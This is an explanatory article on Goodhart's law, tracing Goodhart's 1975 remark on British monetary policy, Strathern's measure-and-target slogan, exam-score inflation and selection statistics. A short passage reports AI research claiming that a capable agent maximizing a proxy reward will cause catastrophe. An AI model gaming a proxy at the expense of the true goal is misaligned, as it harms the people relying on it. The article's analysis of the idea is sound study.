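# Goodhart's law and its restatements, from monetary policy to AI alignment

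## Proxies, goals and five questions to ask of any statement of the law

Goodhart's law is a name for several related claims about what happens when people start to steer by a number they had previously only watched. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity" tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the law through a shorter version in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four variants for readers who work on AI, economics and public policy.

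The 1975 remark and the slogan are different claims. The remark is about a regularity, a pattern that links two quantities, such as the amount of money in an economy and the level of prices. The slogan is about how well one quantity works as a measure, and it drops the remark's hedge ("tend to"). Someone can accept the remark and doubt the slogan, as the writer Dan Davies does in *goodhart as epistemologist*. He points out that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, without temperature becoming a bad measure of anything. Goodhart considers the two more alike. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he wrote that Strathern "restated the same concept".

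### Marks and learning

A goal is what someone wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. A school wants its pupils to learn, but nobody can see learning directly, so the school sets an exam and uses the mark instead. The mark is a proxy, or measure, which is a quantity people can observe and use in place of the goal. A proxy becomes a target once someone rewards, trains or selects people or machines for raising it, as when a university admits students by their marks or a government funds schools by them. Sometimes people can count the goal itself. Officials who want less smallpox count smallpox cases, and the only remaining gap is between actual and reported cases.

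The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, distinguishes three ways a proxy can miss its goal. Each can happen in a school. An exam can cover only some of what matters, such as algebra but not curiosity. It can cover everything that matters but weight the parts crudely. Or the school can record something that merely correlates with learning, such as attendance.

The usual evidence for a proxy is correlation, a number between −1 and 1. If the correlation between marks and knowledge is near 1, pupils with higher marks nearly always know more; if it is 0, marks are no guide. But a correlation describes one group under one set of conditions. In *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, the economist G. R. Steele (1999) stressed that a regularity can be genuine and still depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. A correlation measured when nobody's job depended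 on marks, for example, may not hold once jobs do. A correlation also doesn't show that it is wise to raise the proxy as far as possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts this in symbols: if M is the proxy and V the goal, then Corr(M, V) > 0 in some reference population does not imply that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V. A school that searched every possible timetable for the one with the best marks might well choose one that spends the year on past papers.

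The distribution of a quantity describes which values occur and how often. Marks in a large year group often follow something like a bell curve, with most pupils near the middle. The tail is the far end of the distribution, where the rare extreme values lie, and under a bell curve it thins out very fast. If the average mark is 60 and the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is 10, about one pupil in 44 gets more than 80 and only one in 740 gets more than 90. Personal wealth has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would allow.

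Tails matter because optimization moves towards them. Optimization pressure is how strongly something pushes outcomes towards high values of the proxy. The simplest way to apply it is selection, which means choosing among existing cases by their proxy score without changing any of them. Suppose a university admits pupils by exam mark, and each mark is the sum of what the pupil knows (average 60, standard deviation 8) and luck on the day (average 0, standard deviation 6). If knowledge and luck are independent and both follow bell curves, marks have a standard deviation of 10.

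| Whom the university admits | Average mark | Average knowledge | Correlation of mark and knowledge within the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 60 | 60 | 0.80 |
| Top tenth by mark | 78 | 71 | 0.48 |
| Top hundredth by mark | 87 | 77 | 0.38 |

Nobody cheated, and the university did nothing to the pupils. A very high mark usually takes both knowledge and luck, so a stricter cutoff selects pupils with more of both. This is the simplest model in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, where selection means keeping only the cases whose proxy score reaches some threshold. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also treats pressure as rising when the share of cases kept shrinks towards zero. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) gives the example of basketball, where skill correlates with height, but the best few players among the tallest people are unlikely to be the tallest of all.

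Intervention, by contrast, means acting on the world to change the proxy or its causes. A teacher who spends more time on algebra intervenes, and both marks and learning should go up. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two less successful cases. If a teacher trains general test-taking skill, pupils may do better on any exam, but scores on two different exams will probably correlate less than before, because the teacher has changed one of the traits that affect both. If the teacher simply changes the grades, marks rise but learning does not, and the marks no longer give any information about learning.

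### Has learning risen, or only marks?

It is hard to tell from the marks alone which of these has happened. The standard check is a second test that nobody has much reason to game. Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* uses "test score inflation" for gains on high-stakes exams that outpace gains on low-stakes ones, and finds considerable inflation in several US states.

Newer estimates come from *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), which compares the state tests used to hold American schools accountable with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a lower-stakes national test given to samples of pupils. The data cover reading and mathematics in two grades from 2009 to 2024. Over a two-year period, the state tests overstated progress on the national test by about 0.05 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 52nd percentile.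 Teaching to the test and cheating are possible causes, but so are legitimate differences in what the two tests cover. The two trends still moved together, with estimated correlations from about 0.5 to 0.9 depending on the years and on assumptions about error. Because the national test relies on samples, its short-term trends are noisy, and in some cases a statistically adjusted state trend was the better estimate of true progress on it. The state tests thus remained useful after years as targets, although they somewhat overstated progress.

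England has built the check into its exam system. Each year a sample of 15- and 16-year-olds sits the National Reference Test, whose questions resemble those of the GCSE exams taken at that age. *The National Reference Test* (2026), a guide for teachers from the exams regulator, Ofqual, calls it a "no-stakes" test because no pupil or school gets a result and nobody uses it to judge schools. When the guide came out in February 2026, Ofqual had never changed a grade boundary because of the test, but it did so that August. The test had shown a sustained rise since 2017 in mathematics at grade 7, one of the higher grades. Ofqual's *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026) records an instruction to the exam boards to let that rise show in the upper mathematics grades. Ofqual gave no such instruction for English language, where the test had shown no such rise.

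### Paraphrase drift

Paraphrase drift is change in the content of a claim as people restate it, while its name and authority stay the same. Goodhart's law has drifted a good deal, and the drift can be traced in citations. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives the slogan as Goodhart's law and cites both Goodhart's 1975 paper and Strathern's 1997 paper for it. Neth also gives the slogan but cites Goodhart without Strathern, though the wording is not Goodhart's.

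The terms used to discuss the law also vary in meaning. John and colleagues propose "proxy failure" for all such effects, by which they mean only a divergence of the proxy from the goal, which can be partial. Neth adopts the term but asks when maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes, and Neth's first definition of proxy failure requires that the true value eventually goes down. The university that admits the top 1% by mark suffers proxy failure in John and colleagues' sense, because marks and knowledge have diverged, but not in Neth's, because its students know more than any other group it could have picked by mark.

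*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI agents, makes a larger jump. One of its results is that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward will bring about catastrophe, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. The paper quotes Goodhart's slogan and presents this result as a formal version of the law, but the slogan is about the quality of a measure and doesn't mention catastrophe.

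A restatement of the law can be truer or more useful than the original, but evidence for one version does not carry over to another just because they share a name. What happened to British money in the 1970s has no bearing on whether the theorem about AI agents holds, and a proof of that theorem would not show whether exam marks become a worse measure when schools chase them.

### Five questions

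Since the name does not settle which claim someone is making, it helps to put the same five questions to every version.

What breaks? It could be a statistical relation, the usefulness of a measure, or the goal itself. In the table of admissions, not all three break. Among the top hundredth, the correlation between marks and knowledge is less than half what it was, and the average mark overstates knowledge by about ten points. Marks have become a poor way to rank students within that group, though they worked as a way to choose it. The goal has not suffered, since average knowledge is 17 points higher than in the year group as a whole. This case counts for Manheim and Garrabrant, who define their effects by the statistical relation, but not for someone who takes Goodhart's law to mean that the goal suffers.

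Anyone looking for a remedy most needs to know who or what breaks the link between a proxy and its goal. Selection alone can break it, as in the admissions case, and so can the controller's own action, as when a teacher drills test technique. The people being measured can also game the proxy. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and therefore gives credit for questions. Pupils then ask pointless ones, and learning may suffer. Keeping the criteria secret, one of Manheim's suggestions, might stop the pointless questions but would do nothing about luck in an exam. The word "gaming" can also mislead, because John and colleagues argue that the same divergence appears without any intention to cheat wherever an imperfect proxy is used to reward or select something, as in machine learning and evolution.

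How much optimization pressure does it take for a proxy to fail? Manheim and Garrabrant treat this as a matter of degree, whereas in the slogan a measure either is a target or is not. They say that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is why they think AI deserves special attention. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the outcome also depends on the degree of pressure. Besides its catastrophe result, the paper gives a second, called "Goldilocks' Law": however little information about the true goal a proxy can carry, some proxy will still improve on present performance if the constraints on the agent are tight enough.

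Versions also differ in how certain they make the effect. The economist Noah Smith, in *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013), called the 1975 sentence obviously false because of hand-washing. Places where people washed their hands more had less communicable disease, and the correlation held after governments promoted hand-washing. Smith granted that some people misreport their hand-washing, but thought this small compared with the real compliance. A single exception refutes the claim that the effect always happens, but not the claim that it tends to happen. The example is more useful as a hint about where the tendency fails. Hand-washing prevents disease, so promoting it reduces disease, much as teaching more algebra raises an algebra mark by improving students' algebra. At the other extreme, Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the gap from the admissions example, where the proxy overstates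 the goal at the top, is unavoidable with any inexact measure. Even an unavoidable gap may not cause harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the goal.

The goal can keep rising, though by less than the proxy indicates, or it can stop responding or fall. Under selection, the outcome depends largely on the tails of two distributions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* compares the tail of the goal with the tail of the error, the part of the proxy that has nothing to do with the goal. When the goal has the heavier tail, stronger selection keeps raising the goal. When the error's tail is heavier by comparison, very strong selection becomes useless, and when it is heavier still, such selection does harm. Past some point, each tightening of the cutoff then lowers the average of the goal, in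 the worst cases without limit.

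## Goodhart's 1975 remark about money in Britain

Goodhart made the remark at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, when he was a monetary adviser at the Bank of England, Britain's central bank. He was drawing on a regularity called the demand for money, which relates how much money people hold to their incomes, the price level and interest rates. The Bank's economists had estimated this relation from data for the 1950s and 1960s. In 1971 the Bank changed the rules for British banks, and the relation failed almost at once for one definition of money but held up fairly well for another.

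### The demand for money

Goodhart and Crockett explain in *The importance of money*, a Bank research paper of 1970, that people hold cash and bank balances for convenience, so that they don't have to match every purchase to an incoming payment. They give up whatever else the same sum would have bought, including assets that pay interest. People should therefore hold more money when incomes and prices rise, and less when other assets pay more.

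A central bank's ability to steer the economy through the quantity of money depends on how reliable this behaviour is. Goodhart and Crockett wrote that if it varies a good deal, changes in the money supply may have a "powerful but erratic" effect. They also noted that the set of assets people accept as payment "is not immutable over time".

The Bank's usual way of writing the relation appears in a 1974 research paper by the Bank economist Graham Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. In slightly simplified form:

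ln M*ₜ = a₀ + a₁ ln Yₜ + ln Pₜ + a₃ ln(1 + rₜ)

M* is the money people want to hold in quarter t, Y is real income (income corrected for inflation), P is the price level and r is the interest rate on some other asset. Because the equation uses logarithms, an a₁ of 0.5 means that a 1% rise in real income raises the money people want by 0.5%. The coefficient on prices is assumed to be 1, since people should need twice as much money if all prices double. The coefficient a₃ should be negative.

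People do not adjust at once. Hacche assumed that each quarter they close a fixed share, 1 − γ, of the gap between the money they have and the money they want:

ln Mₜ = γ ln Mₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ) ln M*ₜ

Substituting the first equation into the second leaves only observable quantities, so an economist can estimate the coefficients from past data. For broad money, Hacche estimated γ at 0.64, so people closed about 36% of the gap each quarter. A 1% rise in real income raised their holdings by 0.16% in the same quarter and by 0.45% in the long run.

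The regularity was never very tight. In three of Hacche's four equations, the estimated effect of real income was too uncertain to rule out zero. Hacche attributed this to estimating from quarterly changes, which avoids a bias caused by using levels. But the equations followed past movements in money closely enough that an earlier Bank paper had called them "a useful guide for monetary policy".

M1, the narrower definition of money, is cash plus sight deposits, which people can spend on demand. M3 adds time deposits, including certificates of deposit, which the holder can sell to someone else, and the large "wholesale" deposits that companies place with banks. People hold M1 mostly to make payments, but they hold a good deal of M3 to earn interest, so M3 is sensitive to the interest rates banks choose to pay.

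### The 1971 reform

Before 1971 the large high-street banks ran a cartel, with official support, in which they all paid depositors 2 percentage points less than the Bank of England's official interest rate. The authorities controlled lending directly by setting a ceiling for each bank. The ceilings had been in force for about six years when John Fforde, a senior Bank official, wrote a paper on Christmas Eve 1970 urging the Bank to abolish them.

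The ceilings worked badly partly because of the British overdraft. A company with an agreed overdraft could borrow up to its limit whenever it liked, so borrowers rather than the bank determined how fast lending grew. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, a memoir of the reform, adds that companies borrowed sooner when they expected tighter controls because they feared losing their overdrafts.

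The Bank published its plan, also called *Competition and Credit Control*, in May 1971 and put it into effect by September. The banks gave up their cartel, the authorities removed the ceilings, and the Bank now meant to control credit through interest rates and by buying and selling government debt. Every bank had to hold certain reserve assets worth 12.5% of its relevant deposits, and the Bank could call for "special deposits", which banks had to place with it and could not lend.

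The Bank used the old equations to argue for the reform. In a paper for the Treasury, it pointed out that Goodhart and Crockett's estimates had shown no statistically significant effect on M3 when ceilings were introduced, so there was no reason to expect one when they were removed. This inference applied a relation from years when the cartel fixed deposit rates to a system without a cartel. In 2014 Goodhart thought the inference might have been right if the cartel had stayed.

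### Ten quarters of forecasts

Hacche fitted the equations to data from the last quarter of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then used them to forecast the next ten quarters. Each forecast started from the previous quarter's actual money stock, so errors did not carry over from one quarter to the next, which made the test fairly easy. Hacche counted an error as significant if it was more than twice the equation's typical error. If the equations had stayed valid, about one forecast in twenty should have had an error that large.

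| | M1 | M3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical quarterly error, 1963–71 | 1.35% | 0.95% |
| Actual growth, third quarter of 1971 to first quarter of 1974 | about 20% | about 75% |
| Quarters in which the forecast was too low, out of ten | 7 | 9 |
| Quarters in which it was significantly too low | 2 | 8 |

M3 fitted better than M1 before the reform and much worse afterwards. The largest errors were for companies' holdings, where one forecast was off by over 11%. M1 also had errors, but chance alone would produce two or more significant errors in ten about one time in twelve.

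Hacche argued that the errors arose because the reform had worked. Banks that could now set their own rates bid for large deposits and began to issue certificates of deposit in their own names. Between September 1971 and the end of 1972, the value of certificates in private hands rose from about £420 million to £1,470 million. Broad money had become a better investment, and companies bought more of it. The pattern of errors fits this account, because M1 contains none of the deposits the banks were bidding for. Canada had a similar experience after it abolished its own bankers' cartel in 1967.

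The economists M. J. Artis and M. K. Lewis argued instead that people's demand for money had not changed and that there was more money than they wanted to hold. Hacche asked why, in that case, there was no excess of M1, and why companies with unwanted money were borrowing so heavily.

If the missing factor was the interest on money itself, adding it should fix the equation. Hacche refitted the M3 equation on data to the end of 1972, including the rate on certificates of deposit from the end of 1971, and forecast the next five quarters. Two forecasts were too low and three too high, and only one error, in the first quarter of 1974, was significant. When refitted without the new rate, the equation implied that money would never settle at any level after a change in income.

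This is a partial repair at best. Hacche tried four versions of the new variable and chose one partly because it forecast well, so the five quarters were no longer an independent test. The estimated long-run effect of income on M3 also roughly doubled, from 0.45 to about 1, which Hacche took as a sign that the new rate did not account for the whole failure. For companies' holdings, the forecasts were now too high in four of the five quarters. Hacche concluded that it would be rash to count on a stable demand for money once the rules for banks change. This conclusion is close to Goodhart's remark of a year earlier, with the change in rules given as the cause.

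Later work at the Bank gave similar results. Hotson (2010), a former Bank economist, reports in the history *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* that equations for M1 stayed reasonably stable through the 1970s, while two colleagues who searched for a simple M3 equation in 1977 found none. The most robust equation linked the demand for banknotes to consumer spending, and the Bank used it to tell its printing works how many notes to print.

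### What Goodhart expected in February 1971

Goodhart had partly foreseen this. In February 1971, three months before the Bank published its plan, he was asked to assess the consequences and wrote that the case for concentrating on M1 was "very powerful". If the Bank kept using M3, it "should be misled after the structural change by substitution effects" that might be large and would have little bearing on the economy as a whole. He also listed the objections to switching: M3 was "hallowed" as the official index, it was linked to another official credit measure, and adequate monthly figures for M1 did not yet exist.

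He also wanted the Bank to consider keeping a power to cap the interest that banks could offer on deposits. The paper sent to the Treasury toned down the advice on M1 and left out the cap. Goodhart writes that nothing in the paper was untrue, but that the Bank drafted it to calm the Treasury's fears.

He missed the mechanism that caused much of the damage. To win business, the banks raised the rates they paid on deposits while keeping their lending rates low. Sometimes a company could borrow from one bank and deposit the money at a profit in another. This trade, known as the "merry-go-round", added to both lending and M3 without financing any spending. The gap between the two rates had been constant under the cartel, so nobody could have estimated from the old data what would happen when it changed. Special deposits, the Bank's tool for restraining the banks, made things worse by narrowing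 the gap further.

By autumn 1973 M3 was growing at almost 30% a year. Goodhart, just back from a sabbatical, proposed a penalty on banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. The Bank introduced it at the end of the year as the "corset". It was similar to the power he had asked for in 1971.

### "Control purposes" without a published target

Britain had no published target for money when Goodhart made his remark in Sydney in 1975, though people who know the slogan often imagine one. Hotson dates the first British target to July 1976, when the government announced a growth rate for M3. Published targets were new elsewhere too, with West Germany starting in late 1974 and the United States, Switzerland and Canada following in 1975.

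In his later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart writes that central banks, including Britain's, began to adopt monetary targets in the early 1970s. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (M1, M3 or another definition of money) whose past relation to national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdowns "seemed most extreme" for the aggregates the countries had chosen.

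In Britain's case, "target" must mean something looser than a published number. M3 was the official index by early 1971. Hacche wrote in 1974 that the authorities had been giving more weight to the monetary aggregates as indicators, but that they "do not directly control the money stock" and tried to influence it through interest rates. Goodhart discussed "control" in the same sense in his February 1971 papers, asking how far the Bank would have to move interest rates to get the money growth it wanted. His remark therefore concerned officials who relied on an estimated relation in choosing policy. This reading also fits another sentence quoted by Steele, in which Goodhart said that past statistical relations "depended on the particular kind of policy aim pursued by the authorities" and might not continue if the policy changed.

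M3 stopped tracking income mainly because the authorities had freed the banks to compete, and the banks did so. Nobody had given any bank an M3 figure to hit. In the popular story, as told in *Big data*, a blog post on the law from the think tank Radix, bankers put in extra effort or reinterpret their work to please their superiors and meet the target. That is a plausible account of a hospital waiting list, but not of British banks in 1972. Control came closest to affecting the measure itself when special deposits fed the merry-go-round.

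The international pattern in the encyclopedia entry would be better evidence that control itself does harm, but Goodhart gives no figures for it, and the way countries chose their aggregates could explain some of the pattern. Suppose a central bank compares five equally reliable aggregates and picks the one that has fitted best. Its fit will probably get worse even if nobody tries to control anything, because part of the good fit was chance. That would bring it back to the level of the others but not below it. So control probably had an effect if the chosen aggregates ended up as the least reliable of all, but chance could explain the result if they only fell the furthest.

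Britain's later published targets were not a clean test of the remark either. Hotson writes that officials knew from the start that they had no usable econometric model of M3, and that the regime rested on "a conceit intended to shackle the state's spending bureaucracies". In 1980 the government cut interest rates from a record 17% while the version of M3 it targeted was still growing too fast, and it conceded that the money supply had been a "wayward mistress". It stopped publishing targets in 1987.

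### Two wordings

The remark circulates in two forms. In one, any observed regularity "will tend to collapse" under pressure for control. In the other, "whenever a government seeks to rely on" such a regularity, "that regularity will collapse". Only the second specifies that the actor is a government, and it omits the qualifier "tend to".

Goodhart's later publications use the hedged form. It appears in the encyclopedia entry, in the abstract of Goodhart (2006), an article on the euro area, and in a 2023 paper on machine learning. The unhedged form appears in the introduction by Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker (2018) to *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking*, a book in Goodhart's honour, and in *Charles Goodhart*, a biography on the website socialscience.international. Both cite page 96 of Goodhart's 1984 collection, *Monetary Theory and Practice*. But Goodhart names a 1984 publication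 as the best place to find the hedged sentence, so both versions are attributed to him and to the same year.

Sources also differ on which 1975 paper to cite. Goodhart gave two papers to the Australian conference volumes, "Monetary Relationships" and "Problems of Monetary Management". A bibliography published by the Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, places the first mention of the law in "Problems of Monetary Management", but the blogger Sam Young (2025), in *goodharts law or duck shoving*, cites "Monetary Relationships". The reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes operating the 1971 system as "troublesome and at times unhappy" and offers the experience to illustrate themes that might matter in other countries.

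By 1986, eleven years before Strathern's slogan, the remark had also started to change from a claim about a regularity between two quantities to a claim about a fault in one of them. *Lawgiver returns* (1986), a short item in The Spectator on Goodhart's return to the City, credited him with the lesson that a statistic which gives true readings when used for observation gives false ones when used for control.

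In the encyclopedia entry, Goodhart calls the sentence a "humorous, throwaway line" based on "limited empirical observation", and says that others, including Keith Hoskin and Strathern, brought it into the wider social sciences.

### The Lucas critique

Goodhart contrasts his remark with the Lucas critique, which did have a worked-out theory behind it. In this critique, published in 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relations between economic quantities reflect decisions people made under a particular policy. If the policy changes, people have reason to decide differently, and the old relations no longer predict what will happen. Steele illustrates this with a government that notices that births follow sales of wedding rings and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples then marry without rings or have children without marrying.

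The critique comes with a remedy, which is to model people's decisions themselves, meaning what they want and what they can do, and work out how they would respond to the new policy. Steele finds Goodhart's law more pessimistic because it offers no remedy. For the Bank in 1971, this approach would have meant asking what a profit-seeking bank does when it is free to choose its deposit rate, and how a company treasurer responds. Hacche's extra interest rate partly did this, but it summarised how depositors had behaved during five quarters and would not have predicted how the banks would respond to the next change of rules.

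In the encyclopedia entry, Goodhart says his law "encapsulates the core" of the Lucas critique but is "rather more general". Lucas's argument is about the people a policy controls. Goodhart adds the controllers, who may change their own behaviour, or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate, to claim they have met a target. This extension fits audits and waiting lists better than the British demand for money. He wrote it decades after 1975, when people were already applying the law to such cases.

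### A model with a correction

Goodhart later helped supply the theory that his 1975 remark lacked. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who fits a prediction model, such as a lender's credit score, to honest historical data and then publishes the model. Future applicants see it and can falsify the information they submit, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. Each applicant chooses the lie with the largest gain net of that cost.

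Suppose the score gives β points for each unit of some input, such as savings, and that overstating the input by a units is a burden to the applicant equivalent to losing ca²/2 points. The applicant does best by overstating by a = β/c, which inflates the score by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, everyone overstates by half a unit and gains one point, with a burden equivalent to half a point. Applicants lie more about inputs with larger weights, which is why the paper finds that common methods for keeping a model's weights small, such as ridge regression, also reduce the bias from manipulation.

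A lender who knows the cost of lying can remove the bias completely. If lying raises everyone's score by one point, the lender subtracts one point from every score. If the cost depends on the percentage by which people exaggerate, those with larger true values exaggerate by more, so the lender must instead reduce the weight on that input. Predictions are then as accurate as they were on honest data. Applicants are worse off, because they still bear the cost of lying but no longer gain from it. They keep lying because anyone who stopped would lose a point.

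The correction depends on the strong assumptions that the lender knows the cost of lying and that this cost is the same for everybody. Hennessy and Goodhart acknowledge earlier work by Frankel and Kartik in which applicants differ and the bias cannot be eliminated. The paper also assumes that the true relation between inputs and outcomes never changes, but in 1971 it did. Companies actually moved their money rather than misreporting their deposits. The model therefore covers the kind of gaming in Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant, but leaves out most of what happened to M3.

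### Answers to the five questions

Goodhart's 1975 remark was about the breakdown of a relation linking money to income, prices and interest rates. M3 was no harder to count than before, but it had become a worse guide to spending. The goal, low inflation, does not appear in the remark.

The statistical relation broke down because policy changed and banks and companies responded to the change. There was no cheating in the ordinary sense, and selection alone would not have broken the relation. The nearest match among Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants is the causal one, in which the regulator's own action disturbs the relation.

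Goodhart did not specify how much pressure it takes to break a statistical regularity. The British case can't show this either, because the Bank changed the rules all at once. The 2023 paper does quantify the effect of pressure. In the simplest case, doubling the weight on an input doubles the misreporting of that input and quadruples the bias.

Goodhart was right to say only that a regularity will "tend" to collapse. The M1 relation largely survived the same reform, which is hard to reconcile with a law that holds whenever a government relies on a regularity. People had a new reason to move money into or out of M3 but not M1, and Goodhart could say in advance which of the two was at risk.

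Inflation peaked at over 25% in the years after the 1972–73 boom, and monetarist critics blamed the loss of control over credit. Goodhart thought that much of the growth in M3 was artificial and meant little for the real economy, though he agreed that loose monetary policy had fed the boom. He also pointed to the 1973 oil shock and the indexing of wages to prices, but did not try to say how much each factor had contributed.

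## The slogan about measures and targets

Goodhart's remark reached people outside economics through two British academics writing about accountability. In a 1996 book chapter on "the awful idea of accountability", Keith Hoskin stated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern cited the chapter a year later in *'Improving ratings'* and wrote the version of the law that most people now know.

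Hoskin thought the law was inescapable because he saw it as a consequence of accountability, which he considered a modern invention. Strathern traces that invention to university examinations. A 1792 proposal at Cambridge called for examiners to mark every answer with a number, so that they could declare one candidate "Number One". Strathern writes that "if human performance could be measured, then targets could be set" (quoted in *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, a blog post by Unintended Consequences). A mark records what one student did and gives the next student something to aim for, which Strathern, following Hoskin, calls a conflation of "is" and "ought".

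Strathern's sentence is a little milder than Hoskin's. Strathern writes "a measure" instead of "every measure", which allows exceptions, as "a dog has four legs" does. Strathern also claims only that the measure ceases to be good, which is weaker than Hoskin's claim that it becomes bad.

Most of Strathern's paper is about the auditing of universities. By the 1990s national assessors were rating British departments on their teaching and research, and Strathern objected that the teaching ratings were based on a department's procedures and not on what its students knew. Strathern also claims that audit does harm, writing that it "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits", but this is about audit as a whole, whereas the slogan comes in a passage about exam results.

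### Strathern's example of the upper second

Right after the slogan, Strathern gives the example of the 2.1, or upper second, the second-highest of the four classes of honours degree at British universities. The more people expect a 2.1, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances", meaning the less it helps to tell candidates apart.

Suppose an employer knows only whether each applicant has at least a 2.1, and a share p of graduates do. The employer can tell two graduates apart only if exactly one of them has at least a 2.1. If the two are picked at random, the chance of this is 2p(1 − p). It is highest, at 50%, when half of graduates have at least a 2.1. It falls to 18% when 90% do, and to zero when everyone does.

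Employers do use the 2.1 this way. According to the news article *University degrees*, most recruiters begin by excluding applicants without one, and the share of candidates reaching that standard rose from 61% to 66% in the years after 2007/08. By the formula, the chance that a 2.1 separates two graduates fell from 48% to 45%. That loss is small, and the measure is still far from the point at which it "ceases" to be good. An article in Times Higher Education predicted that if a 2.1 became the norm, employers would demand another reliable way to choose between applicants.

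The formula contains nothing about why the share rose. Examiners may have become more generous, or students may have worked harder because they knew about the employers' cutoff, a possibility *University degrees* raises. If students worked harder, they would have learned more, but the 2.1 would still be less useful for telling them apart. Strathern's claim is about a measure becoming less able to distinguish people, and it does not imply that they learn less.

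Whether the 2.1 has become a bad measure therefore depends on what people use it for. Alison Wolf, in *What can we measure?*, a talk on educational assessment, distinguishes selecting people from certifying them. Selection requires fine distinctions between candidates, but a certificate such as a driving licence only has to show correctly who meets the standard. A driving test that 95% of people pass is nearly useless for ranking drivers but may be an excellent check on whether they can drive. The slogan fits Strathern's example because employers were using the 2.1 to select. Wolf thinks much of the trouble with British exams comes from using one exam for several purposes at once.

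### What the shorter sentence lost and gained

The 1975 remark is about a regularity, so anyone who applies it has to name two quantities and the relation between them. The slogan has only one quantity and leaves open what a "good measure" is good for. The next sentence in Strathern's paper explains this, but people rarely quote it, and those who do sometimes trim it. Unintended Consequences quotes it without "a 2.1", which turns a point about one boundary between degree classes into a point about examination performance in general.

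The slogan also omits Goodhart's hedge and his phrase "control purposes", which implies an official who relies on the regularity when choosing policy. A target implies someone who sets it too, but readers of the slogan naturally think of the people who have to meet it. Britain had no published target for broad money in 1975, so the slogan, read literally, does not cover the case that gave the law its name.

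In exchange, the slogan applies much more widely, including to hospitals, police forces and football clubs, without needing an estimated equation. It is also far easier to remember, because its words are ordinary and it repeats "measure". McIntyre (2000) fairly said, on a Cambridge web page about the law, that Strathern had restated it "more succinctly and more generally".

### Other rewordings

Others besides Strathern rewrote the law, and most of them made it more certain. The economist Jon Danielsson put it as "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes". His version keeps the statistical relationship and its use for policy, which the slogan drops, but it turns a tendency into a rule without exceptions. Danielsson added a corollary for banking, that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it. If a regulator makes many banks limit their risk with similar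 models, a fall in prices can push them all to sell the same assets at once, and prices then swing more than the models predicted from calmer times.

Wolf gives the law as "any measure used for control becomes unreliable" and credits the sentence to Goodhart. This wording combines the slogan's subject, a measure, with the 1975 remark's condition, control. In testing, "reliable" has the technical meaning that a candidate would get about the same score on another day or from another marker, but Wolf's examples are not about reliability in that sense. When Texas introduced a test to weed out illiterate and innumerate teachers, an outside agency built it to the highest technical standards. The teachers' union organised intensive study sessions, and over 95% passed. Almost all of those who failed were experienced vocational teachers or worked with severely disabled pupils. The test may well have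 been consistent, but it did not identify the people the legislators had in mind, either because the teachers had crammed or because few had ever been illiterate.

Wolf's best case for something stronger than the slogan comes from school mathematics in England. The GCSE exam had tiers of difficulty, and at first pupils could not get a B on the middle tier. In the year a B became possible there, the number taking the top tier halved. Schools steered pupils to the paper on which they were most likely to get a B, and those pupils presumably covered less mathematics. Wolf links this change in what a grade meant to complaints from engineering firms about their apprentices' maths. Schools' choices seem to have damaged the goal as well as the measure, though Wolf reports complaints and not a measured fall in skill.

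Mario Biagioli, who studies the history and law of science, wrote in *Nature* in 2016 that metrics of scientific evaluation are "bound to be abused". In his account of Goodhart's law, an indicator "inexorably ceases to function as that indicator because people start to game it". Neither Goodhart in 1975 nor Strathern had specified gaming as the cause. That explanation fits a researcher who trades citations with friends, but not a student who revises harder to get a 2.1 or a company treasurer who moved money to a better-paying deposit in 1972.

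| Version | What fails | When it fails | How certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goodhart's 1975 remark | A statistical regularity | Under pressure for control | It tends to |
| Hoskin | A measure | When it becomes a target | Every time |
| Strathern | A measure | When it becomes a target | No hedge |
| Danielsson | A statistical relationship | When used for policy | Any such relationship |
| Wolf | A measure | When used for control | Any such measure |
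| Biagioli | An indicator | When people game it | Inexorably |

Some versions leave out even the target. The entry *Goodhart's law* in an open-science glossary defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. McIntyre compares it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, on the grounds that measuring a system usually disturbs it. Neither version fits the English reference test described earlier, which measures pupils without consequences for them or their schools.

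### Who gets the credit

People usually credit the slogan to Goodhart. For example, in a paper on the limits of measurement, the accountants' institute ICAEW describes "Goodhart's law from the 1970s" but gives Strathern's words from 1997. In the same sentence, the institute warns readers about a saying "wrongly attributed to Einstein".

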